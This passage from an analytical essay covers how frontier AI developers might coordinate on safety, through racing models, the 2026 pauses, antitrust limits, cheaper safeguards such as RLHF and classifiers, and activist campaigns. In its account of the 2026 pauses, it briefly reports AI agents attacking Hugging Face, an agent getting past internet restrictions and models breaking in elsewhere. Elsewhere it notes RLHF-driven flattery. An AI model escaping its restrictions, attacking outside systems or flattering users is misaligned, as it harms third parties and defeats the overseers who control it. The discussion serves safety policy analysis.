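It isn't clear whether frontier developers would delay a release if they knew their rivals were doing the same. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said in November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards. If OpenAI would wait once it knew its rivals were waiting, a way to check on them would solve much of the problem. But if it would release its product anyway to take their customers, it would need to face a penalty for doing so.

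*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make AI developers more likely to cooperate. Each condition changes something in the original game. The examples below are illustrative.

| Condition | Change in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each builder thinks the other is more likely to delay | Outsiders work inside both companies and report what they see |
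| Shared upside | The 3 for mutual delay rises | Hospitals buy more AI from an industry without scandals |
| Low exposure | The 0 for waiting alone rises | Long contracts keep customers from leaving during a delay |
| Low advantage | The 4 for shipping alone falls | Large customers refuse untested models |
| Shared downside | The 1 for shipping together falls | An accident at either company damages both |

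An advocate who can't get a law passed can still try to make the payoff for holding back together (the 3) larger than the payoff for shipping while the other builder holds back (the 4). That changes the original game into one in which each builder will hold back if assured that the other will too. As long as shipping is the better choice whatever the other builder does, more trust alone won't change what either builder chooses.

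### More teams and more information

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race with any number of builders in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). The first team to finish builds a transformative AI, and each team chooses how careful to be. The model uses these variables:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and **μ**. A larger μ means that skill matters more to winning and cutting corners matters less.
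- **s** is the safety level a team chooses, between 0 and 1. It is also the chance that the team's AI doesn't cause a disaster.
- **e** is enmity, between 0 and 1, or how much a team minds if somebody else wins.

The team with the highest c − s wins, where c is a team's capability and s is its level of safety, so more safety slows a team down. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0.

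If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, every team settles on the same safety level:

> s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 50 percent and five teams choose 20 percent. Teams choose less safety when there are more of them because each is less likely to win, and a team benefits from safety only if it wins. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 100 percent for two teams and 40 percent for five.

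Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If every team can see how capable the others are, the leader cuts its safety until the second team would gain nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake it. The leader's safety level then equals its lead in capability divided by e, so a narrow lead is dangerous, and more teams mean narrower leads. With μ and e both at 1, safety averages 33 percent for two teams and 17 percent for five, lower in both cases than when the teams knew nothing about capabilities.

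This is a reason for some caution about a plan that OpenAI announced in November. It will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, so that developers can agree on thresholds for safeguards. Rivals could use the same figures to see how close they are to OpenAI. But the teams in the theoretical model can't make agreements, and a common measure may be worth the danger if it helps real developers make them.

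Nobody has measured enmity or μ for a real developer, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety work always slows development. Its most useful lesson for advocates may be that telling a founder a careless rival must not win raises enmity (e), and with it the temptation to cut corners.

### When one careless builder is enough

Carbon dioxide from power stations adds up, so closing one station removes its share of the harm. In a weakest-builder risk, though, one careless builder can cause the whole harm. The table compares the two cases for ten equally sized builders, assuming that careless builders cause disasters independently.

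| Careless builders left | Harm left if it adds up | Chance of disaster if each has a 10% chance | Chance of disaster if each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 41% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each of ten careless builders has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, persuading nine of them to be careful cuts the total risk from 65 to 10 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, persuading nine achieves little, and most of the benefit comes from persuading the last. So before dismissing partial restraint, we need to know how likely a single careless builder is to cause a disaster, as well as whether it could cause one alone.

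*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, a 2023 forum post, places the most advanced AI near the 90 percent end. It argues that people are safe only if nobody ever builds a powerful AI that pursues the wrong goals, so making one company's AI safe doesn't remove the danger. A commenter objected that a safe AI that arrived first could use its head start in technology and resources to defend against later ones. If so, it matters a great deal which builder is careful. The author doubts that defence would win, but calls this a bet.

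### Yudkowsky's case for law alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) starts from the belief that a superintelligence, an AI vastly smarter than people, would probably kill everyone wherever somebody built it. Much of the essay argues against violence towards AI executives, on the grounds that removing one of them wouldn't stop the others. The same reasoning leads him to reject the builder route:

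1. Companies replace leaders who decide to stop.
2. Restraint by some builders buys very little.
3. Therefore only a law that applies everywhere can prevent extinction.

On the first premise, Yudkowsky says that Google would fire Demis Hassabis if he tried to shut down Google DeepMind, and that if Google's founders ended its AI research, the researchers would join other companies. OpenAI's history partly supports him. Its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. The board hadn't given safety as its reason, but employees and investors clearly had the power to reverse a decision that threatened the company.

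There are so few leading developers, though, that it matters who runs them. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so nobody there can fire him. Few people have experience running a frontier developer, so a company that has to find one may lose months. Leaders can also slow down somewhat without losing their jobs, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Altman did in 2026. The premise is much more convincing for a chief executive who wants to leave the race than for one who wants to delay a model.

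The second premise is that closing 5 percent of AI research would delay everyone's death only slightly. Yudkowsky argues that advanced chips are the limiting resource, so if one company closed, others would buy the chips it would have used. But a company that stops development and keeps its data centres for safety research leaves no extra chips for its rivals.

One of five leading developers is much more than 5 percent of the field, but its rivals may be close behind. A leader that stops for good delays the frontier by, at most, roughly its lead over the next developer. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On those figures, one company's departure might delay the frontier by a few months, and the departure of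 every American developer by up to a year. The second delay could be longer if Chinese developers progress partly by copying American ones.

The value of a one-year delay depends on what people could do with it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky thinks people learn to control a new kind of system through trial and error, and that the first serious error with a superintelligence could leave no chance to try again. If he is right, a short delay mostly postpones the disaster.

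The law he proposes is a treaty under which countries would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and would be willing to destroy an illegal one with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. This is more practical than it sounds because the chips have few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest features. A handful of governments could therefore limit the supply without waiting for every country to pass a law.

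The same concentration also weakens the claim that only a universal law would work. Export controls by a few countries, or a deal between the United States and China, might cover nearly every dangerous builder. Both would struggle with chips that companies already own, China's chip industry, and better training methods that need fewer chips, but so would a universal law.

Commenters on the 2023 forum post worried that a body strong enough to prevent dangerous AI forever could become a tyranny. Yudkowsky answers that countries slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship. That is a fair precedent for slowing a technology, but several countries still acquired the bomb, and a system with that many failures would not be enough if the weakest-builder risk is near 90 percent.

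### Anthropic's changed pledge and the pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety framework a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The old promise committed Anthropic to delay even if the other builder shipped, which in the two-builder game means accepting a payoff of 0.

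Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, found that OpenAI's framework already let its chief executive deploy more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers did so.

Both companies still paused some of their work later in the year, starting after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In the table, reinforcement learning means training by trial and reward, and pretraining means the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

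| Developer | What it paused | Length | Cause | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in summer | The July attack | Ended |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The July attack | Ended |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | From September | An agent got past internet restrictions | Unclear |
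| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer | Security and alignment work after its own models' break-ins | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Stronger security and alignment | Continuing |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Risk of misuse | Continuing |

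OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the details of its summer pauses, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the details of Anthropic's. OpenAI said it would end the September pause when it was confident in additional safeguards. In November it said that pause had a "real competitive cost", but the accounts of this statement in NDTV Profit and in Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* don't give an end date.

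UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pretraining delay did not follow an incident, and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

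### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a more capable swarm of agents like the one in July might take over the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
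2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed alone to the first step, letting evaluators in. This step was the easiest to take without rivals, because a company has to give up some secrecy and staff time but doesn't have to fall behind. It could also make later promises more credible, if the evaluators can see enough.

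Altman agreed with Amodei and promised the same access at OpenAI. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Hassabis endorsed a variation within hours. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. So at least two of the leading builders didn't promise to slow their research.

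Evaluators also seem to have received less access than was promised. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-level access, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for a federal law. He still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He hopes for what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and its rivals copy it. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and Amodei says that those companies almost always take more interest afterwards. He admits that this works better for the leading company, but that being ahead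 also speeds up the field.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Over six generations, Anthropic's wait would total 84 days, while the proposed legal wait would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei says would help. Both totals assume that nothing else progresses during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter.

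OpenAI published a proposal within hours of Amodei's. Diario TI reports that OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits among themselves, without a specific role for governments, whereas Amodei wants them set by law. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes his earlier argument, from September, that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

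### How far one company will go alone

The two-builder game makes delay all or nothing, but a real company can wait six weeks. If the wait is shorter than its lead, the company loses some sales but keeps its position. This fits 2026 quite well, when the pauses of known length lasted weeks. The longest release delay was probably Anthropic's, which held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei said this likely used up much of a several-month lead.

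Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic also kept selling new products, including two it released on 9 November. A company that postpones its next training run can still earn money from models it has already trained, so the delay costs much less than withdrawing a product.

Giving up six weeks of pretraining is still a real concession if the work can't be recovered later, and OpenAI's pauses interrupted training on its best models. Competition therefore doesn't make all restraint impossible. But the 2026 pauses can't show how much a company would give up for safety alone, because the companies had other reasons to be careful: regulators were investigating them, another escape could have brought lawsuits, and Anthropic was about to go public.

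Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic, including a rival deciding whether to wait, saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and the company probably did postpone something, since misleading investors carries legal risk. But that disclosure doesn't give OpenAI a way to verify the next delay.

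Rivals may also distrust the person proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic is winning the AI race and shouldn't set the pace. A joint delay would protect the leader's position, while a company in third place would have to accept staying third. That company might value mutual delay at much less than 3.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

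Competition law makes it harder for builders to give each other assurances. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that people could describe a deal to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. An existing law protects some joint research, but it would help only partly.

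Four consumers made that accusation when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. They built their case almost entirely from public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

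Good intentions may not protect builders in court if they agree to limit competition. An engineers' society banned its members from competing on price because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that justification and left it to Congress to decide whether competition was harmful.

Antitrust law can also protect safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the settlement barred them from doing so. A general exemption allowing rivals to agree on the pace of innovation could have covered that conspiracy. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

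Uncertainty about the law can discourage cooperation before any judge has ruled. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people at frontier developers worry that working with competitors would attract regulators' attention. Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow.

The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four versions, all of which begin when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model:

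- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
- Developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests several developers' models, and they agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find a danger.

The first version carries little risk under the Sherman Act because a company that pauses on its own makes no agreement, but no builder can be sure the others will pause too. The second and third versions provide that assurance through the kind of agreement that risks a lawsuit. The fourth version avoids the problem because developers would be obeying a statute instead of a deal with their rivals. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from competition law, but the exemption would face the same veto points as any other bill.

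## Making the safer design the easier choice

A builder that gains from a safer design doesn't need to trust its rivals or wait for them. So an advocate can try to shrink the safety cost, which is whatever a builder gives up in money, time or performance by choosing the safer design. The builder will adopt the design for its own reasons when

> private benefit of the safer design ≥ its safety cost

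The private benefit includes only what the builder gains, such as fewer lawsuits, fewer repairs and customers who will pay more. Preventing harm to strangers counts only if the builder gains from it.

In a hypothetical market, five companies sell AI agents. Each could add a monitor that records what its agents do and stops them from leaving the system they were given. The monitor would benefit some companies more than others because they have different customers.

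| Customers | Private benefit per year | Adopts at a cost of €200,000 | At €100,000 | At €50,000 | At €20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | €300,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospitals | €120,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shops | €60,000 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Game studios | €30,000 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anonymous users | €5,000 | No | No | No | No |

Cutting the yearly cost of the safer design from €200,000 to €20,000 raises the number of companies that adopt it from one to four. The fifth company, whose agents may most need watching, adopts it only when the cost falls to €5,000, because few people would trace a disaster back to that company.

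Raising the benefit works too. If customers paid €40,000 a year more for monitored agents, the company that sells to shops would adopt the safer design even if it cost €100,000 instead of €50,000.

### Free certificates for websites

A website that uses HTTPS encrypts its connection with each visitor, so nobody on the network between them can read or alter the pages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) explained in 2015 that to offer HTTPS, a site's operator has to install a certificate, which is a file signed by a certificate authority. Most authorities charged for certificates, and operators usually installed and renewed them by hand. In EFF's tests, a web developer's first attempt typically took one to three hours.

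Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates in late 2015, with software that could request, install and renew them automatically. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names and had more valid certificates in use than all other browser-trusted authorities combined, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas and colleagues, 2019). The number of domain names is the better measure of adoption, because each certificate lasts only 90 days, so many of the 538 million were renewals.

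eWeek reported that about 39.5 percent of page loads were encrypted when Let's Encrypt started and about 46 percent by August 2016. When Let's Encrypt announced its billionth certificate in February 2020, it put the share at 81 percent. It was then serving about 192 million websites with 13 staff and a budget of roughly $3.35 million, less than two cents per site per year.

Let's Encrypt shares the credit for that rise with Google. In 2014, Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser labelled all unencrypted pages "not secure". These changes gave sites more reason to switch while free certificates made switching cheaper, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

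Some sites also faced a problem that a free certificate didn't solve. An encrypted page can't embed content from an unencrypted one, so sites that relied on older advertising networks had to change networks first (The Intercept, 2014). For a news site that depended on advertising, this could matter far more than the price of a certificate.

### Signal's encryption in WhatsApp

With end-to-end encryption, even the company that carries a message can't read it. This encryption is hard to design well, and a small mistake can expose every conversation. Open Whisper Systems, a small group led by the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike, designed a protocol (the rules that the two phones follow) for its messaging app, Signal. It published the protocol and the code so that anyone could use them instead of designing their own.

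WhatsApp started adding the Signal protocol in November 2014 and finished in April 2016, when it had more than a billion users. Its users didn't have to understand encryption or switch it on, so the protocol protected far more people than would have moved to a new app for privacy.

WhatsApp also gave up unusually little by encrypting messages. It showed no advertisements, so it didn't need to read messages to target ads. Its co-founder Jan Koum, who grew up in Soviet Ukraine, was already concerned about surveillance. His values played a part too, and the free protocol made it easier to act on them.

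Facebook Messenger, owned by the same parent company, introduced the protocol in 2016, but users had to opt in. It began making end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats in December 2023, after rebuilding many of its features to support it. The protocol was free for both apps, but fitting it into the existing product took much more work for Messenger.

### Promising to buy a vaccine

Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia and meningitis, and in the early 2000s they killed several hundred thousand young children a year, mostly in poor countries. Manufacturers had little reason to build vaccine factories for customers who couldn't pay. To give them a reason, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 to an advance market commitment, a promise to pay for a product that meets a set standard once somebody supplies it.

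Manufacturers that joined agreed to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, each received a share of the $1.5 billion as a top-up of $3.50 on its early doses. GSK and Pfizer signed in 2010, each promising 30 million doses a year. For each company this meant

> 300 million doses × $3.50 + $225 million in top-ups = $1.275 billion

The top-ups covered about the first fifth of the doses, when a manufacturer most needs to recover the cost of a new factory.

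Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder (2020) reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments*. Manufacturers had developed three vaccines, and more than 150 million children had received one, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Poor countries also caught up with the rest of the world faster in using the vaccine than in using the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

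The estimate of lives saved, though, includes vaccinations that would have happened without the commitment. Kremer had helped develop the idea he was evaluating. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were already far along when the donors made their pledge, so the money probably did more to expand supply than to encourage invention. Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the scheme overpaid two large companies. The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in late 2019 and cost about $2 a dose.

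A similar promise could work for AI safety if buyers can state what they want precisely enough. Donors could define a vaccine by the immune response it had to produce. Nobody can yet write such a definition for a safe frontier model, but a group of hospitals could promise to buy the first agent monitor that catches a given share of staged breakouts.

### Building defences first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general version of this strategy in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). He doubted that governments could completely prevent anyone from developing a profitable technology. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the danger is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive, so he proposed differential technological development,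 which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

Bostrom wanted builders to develop vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors before biological weapons spread, and defences against self-copying machines before many countries could build such machines. Speeding up these defences can rely on builders' own interests, but slowing a profitable technology, the other half of his proposal, still takes persuasion, pressure or law.

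Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the Ethereum blockchain, developed the idea in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He called his version d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He asked builders to start in four areas:

- **Physical defence:** infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail.
- **Biological defence:** cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that many places can make.
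- **Cyber defence:** safer operating systems, secure chips, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else.
- **Information defence:** tools such as Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users who normally disagree both find them helpful.

Buterin thinks delaying technology usually does a lot of harm, and he distrusts plans that give a small group control over something powerful. Licensing AI developers could reduce the risk of extinction but make permanent tyranny more likely. He also thinks d/acc's message will appeal to developers. The AI safety movement mostly told them to stop, whereas d/acc "gives developers something to do", and they can make money doing it.

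The essay appealed to people who rarely agree. 80,000 Hours noted that Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants light regulation, had shared it approvingly, as had an account devoted to warning that AI could kill everyone. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, set up a programme for defensive companies that covers 12 weeks of living expenses and gives the incubator an option to invest $250,000 in each company. The funding is substantial, but it will mostly go to defences that somebody can sell.

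### The laws Buterin would accept

Critics told Buterin that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, too soon for defences to be ready. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he considered this the most compelling objection and asked which laws he would support if it were right. He remained wary of broad regulation because rules tend to fit the technology of the day, as the cost threshold in California's SB 1047 did, and because governments usually exempt their militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

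His first choice was liability. He would first hold users liable, because they decide what an AI does, and then also the companies that offer or develop it, because many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He also suggested making equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their machines and uses them to cause catastrophic harm. That would give every hospital and power company a reason to buy better security. A company in Hugging Face's position could also have to pay for what somebody else's agents did with its computers.

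If liability wasn't enough, he would accept a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could quietly keep a favoured company's or army's chips running while the rest stopped. Most builders would lose little unless the signatures were withheld.

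Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He expects whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years, and he wants laws to allow time to build defences. So although d/acc starts by influencing what builders choose to make, it also needs laws if dangerous AI arrives before the defences do.

### Nielsen's objections

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen liked much of Buterin's essay but doubted that builders would do enough of what Buterin asked. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), he argued that markets don't reward safety well and that Buterin hadn't explained how to change them. Companies that made Covid-19 vaccines, for example, kept almost none of the value they created. Nielsen thought the world would have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

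The five agent companies have the same problem. Suppose a shared tool would cut the cost of monitoring from €200,000 to €20,000 a year. The company that sells to banks would save €180,000. Three others would start monitoring, with net gains of €100,000, €40,000 and €10,000. The total gain would be €330,000, so a tool that cost €250,000 a year to build and maintain would be worth having. But no single company would gain enough to pay for it, and each would prefer that the others did. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem because sponsors paid for a tool that everyone could use.

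*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) argues that markets supply safety well when customers can see a danger and suffer from it themselves. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, never fully recovered from a series of crashes, and its competitors quickly learned to build safer planes. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, is spread across many people or falls on strangers. On this view, companies will fix a chatbot that deletes a customer's files long before they guard against one that helps a stranger make a pathogen.

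He also thinks it is often unclear what counts as defensive. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may feel safer striking first. Bostrom counted both surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting because they could reduce other risks. Many people see surveillance as a tool of tyranny, and Nielsen suspects few would now describe work on superintelligence as defensive. A funder who misjudges whether a technology is defensive could end up paying for work that increases the danger.

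Nielsen considers Bostrom too dismissive of bans. Door locks don't stop a determined burglar, but people are still better off with them. Societies have given up asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, all of which had large industries behind them.

Nielsen's biggest worry about d/acc is what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivial to make once somebody knew how. If none exist, he finds d/acc very sensible. If some do, he thinks the only reliable protection may be never to discover them, and people can't learn which research to avoid by building defences.

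### Safety work that AI companies wanted

Frontier developers have adopted some safety tools without much argument because the tools saved them work. Every developer has to test its models, and writing the software for each test from scratch is tedious. In May 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, released Inspect, a free program for running such tests, and researchers in companies, governments and universities have since used it. A shared tool also makes it easier for outsiders to repeat a company's test. But it doesn't reduce what a company loses by delaying a release when the result is bad.

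Research can also reduce the computing that a safeguard needs. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. In a 2025 paper, the company reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent in automated tests, but added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. A year later, Anthropic described a version that added only about 1 percent. A developer that would have rejected the first version because of the extra computing might well accept the later one.

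The largest success of this kind, and the most disputed, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model to predict those choices.
3. They train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

Paul Christiano and other researchers worried about AI safety helped develop the method because it is hard to write down exactly what people want a machine to do. In a 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without giving it a formula for a good one.

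In 2022 OpenAI's Long Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3, a language model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred answers from an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The RLHF-trained models also made up facts less often and produced somewhat less toxic text when asked to be respectful, though they weren't less biased. For the largest model, RLHF took less than 2 percent of the computing used in the original training. The safer design easily met the adoption condition because it took little extra computing and customers preferred it.

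OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. ChatGPT's success brought a great deal of money and many new competitors into AI. Critics therefore argue that RLHF made AI more dangerous overall by making it easier to sell. Nielsen says he and many others have argued that some alignment work (research on getting AI to do what people intend) has plausibly sped up progress toward superintelligence.

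Christiano defended the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that other developers would soon have found a way to make language models useful, and that researchers needed to try the simple approach before they could work on harder problems. His first argument seems fairly strong, because training a model on examples of good answers, without any comparisons, already makes it much more helpful. A popular chatbot probably wouldn't have been years away. But even a delay of some months might have been worth something, and nobody can measure how long the delay would have been.

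RLHF also trains models to give answers that people like, which aren't always true or good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. Users had noticed and complained, so the company's commercial interest helped to correct the problem. Users would have had no reason to complain about a model that hid a dangerous ability from them.

### Costs that remain

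Some safeguards will always cost developers money. Delaying a release loses sales, and keeping a model's files private loses the customers who want to run it themselves. Better tools can reduce these losses but not eliminate them, and the remaining losses still matter when a rival can gain customers by skipping the safeguards.

Free tools also help people with bad intentions. Josh Aas, the head of Let's Encrypt, said its goal was to get certificates to everyone on the web, including fraudsters. Encrypting the connection to a fake bank's site keeps eavesdroppers out but doesn't stop the site from collecting the user's password.

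A defensive technology can protect people even when arguments fail to stop someone from building a dangerous one. Clean indoor air helps against a pathogen no matter who made it, and it doesn't have to work perfectly. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, an outbreak shrinks once filters, masks and other measures block more than 60 percent of infections. Because defence works no matter who built the threat, it is especially valuable against a weakest-builder risk, as long as people can defend against the harm. Clean air and secure computers would help against an AI that spread a disease or broke into power stations, but they might not be enough against a superintelligence that looked for whatever its makers had left undefended.

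## Outside pressure and voluntary commitments

Even when better tools have made a safer design cheap, some builders will do better without it. Outsiders can change that by making the unsafe choice more expensive. In private politics, campaigns pressure companies directly, by boycotting, publicizing or rating them, instead of going through government. A successful campaign usually ends in a voluntary commitment. A campaign's effect therefore depends on whether the company gives in and whether it then keeps its word.

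### How a campaign works

The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group, wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests. Most people have never heard of the company that cut their timber, so RAN started with the businesses that bought from it. Kinko's, a chain of copy shops, quickly pledged to stop buying products made from old-growth wood, and the home improvement chain Home Depot agreed to phase them out. RAN then prepared advertisements aimed at shoppers at Lowe's, Home Depot's rival, which gave in before the advertisements ran. Faced with losing part of its market, Boise Cascade agreed to stop logging old-growth forests.

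Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, use RAN's campaigns to illustrate a model with four steps:

1. The campaigners choose a target.
2. They make a demand.
3. They promise a reward if the company agrees, such as public praise, and threaten harm if it refuses, such as demonstrations or bad publicity.
4. The company gives in or refuses.

A company that cares only about profit gives in when

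> profit after conceding + reward ≥ profit from carrying on – harm

Halden AI, the invented developer from earlier, would lose €120 million by accepting proper outside testing. If the campaigners' praise would bring it €20 million of extra business, they have to threaten at least €100 million of harm to get it to accept. If they can threaten €200 million, they can ask for more than testing. In the model, they raise the demand until the company barely prefers accepting to refusing.

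Some companies refuse on principle, whatever the threat. The campaigners therefore also have to consider p, the chance that the target will respond to pressure. Their expected gain is

> p × (value of winning – cost of the reward) – (1 – p) × cost of carrying out the threat

Suppose campaigners value a win at 10, lose 1 by rewarding a company that gives in, and lose 3 by carrying out their threat against one that refuses. They can expect to gain 4.2 by targeting a company with a 60 percent chance of giving in. They would expect to lose 0.6 by targeting one with a 20 percent chance, so they leave it alone.

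Campaigners often target companies that already partly agree with them. When the Rainforest Action Network wanted an American carmaker to do more about climate change, it chose Ford over General Motors, which had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford's chairman had supported environmental causes, and the company had one prominent brand that was easy to attack. It had also just broken a promise to improve the fuel economy of its large cars.

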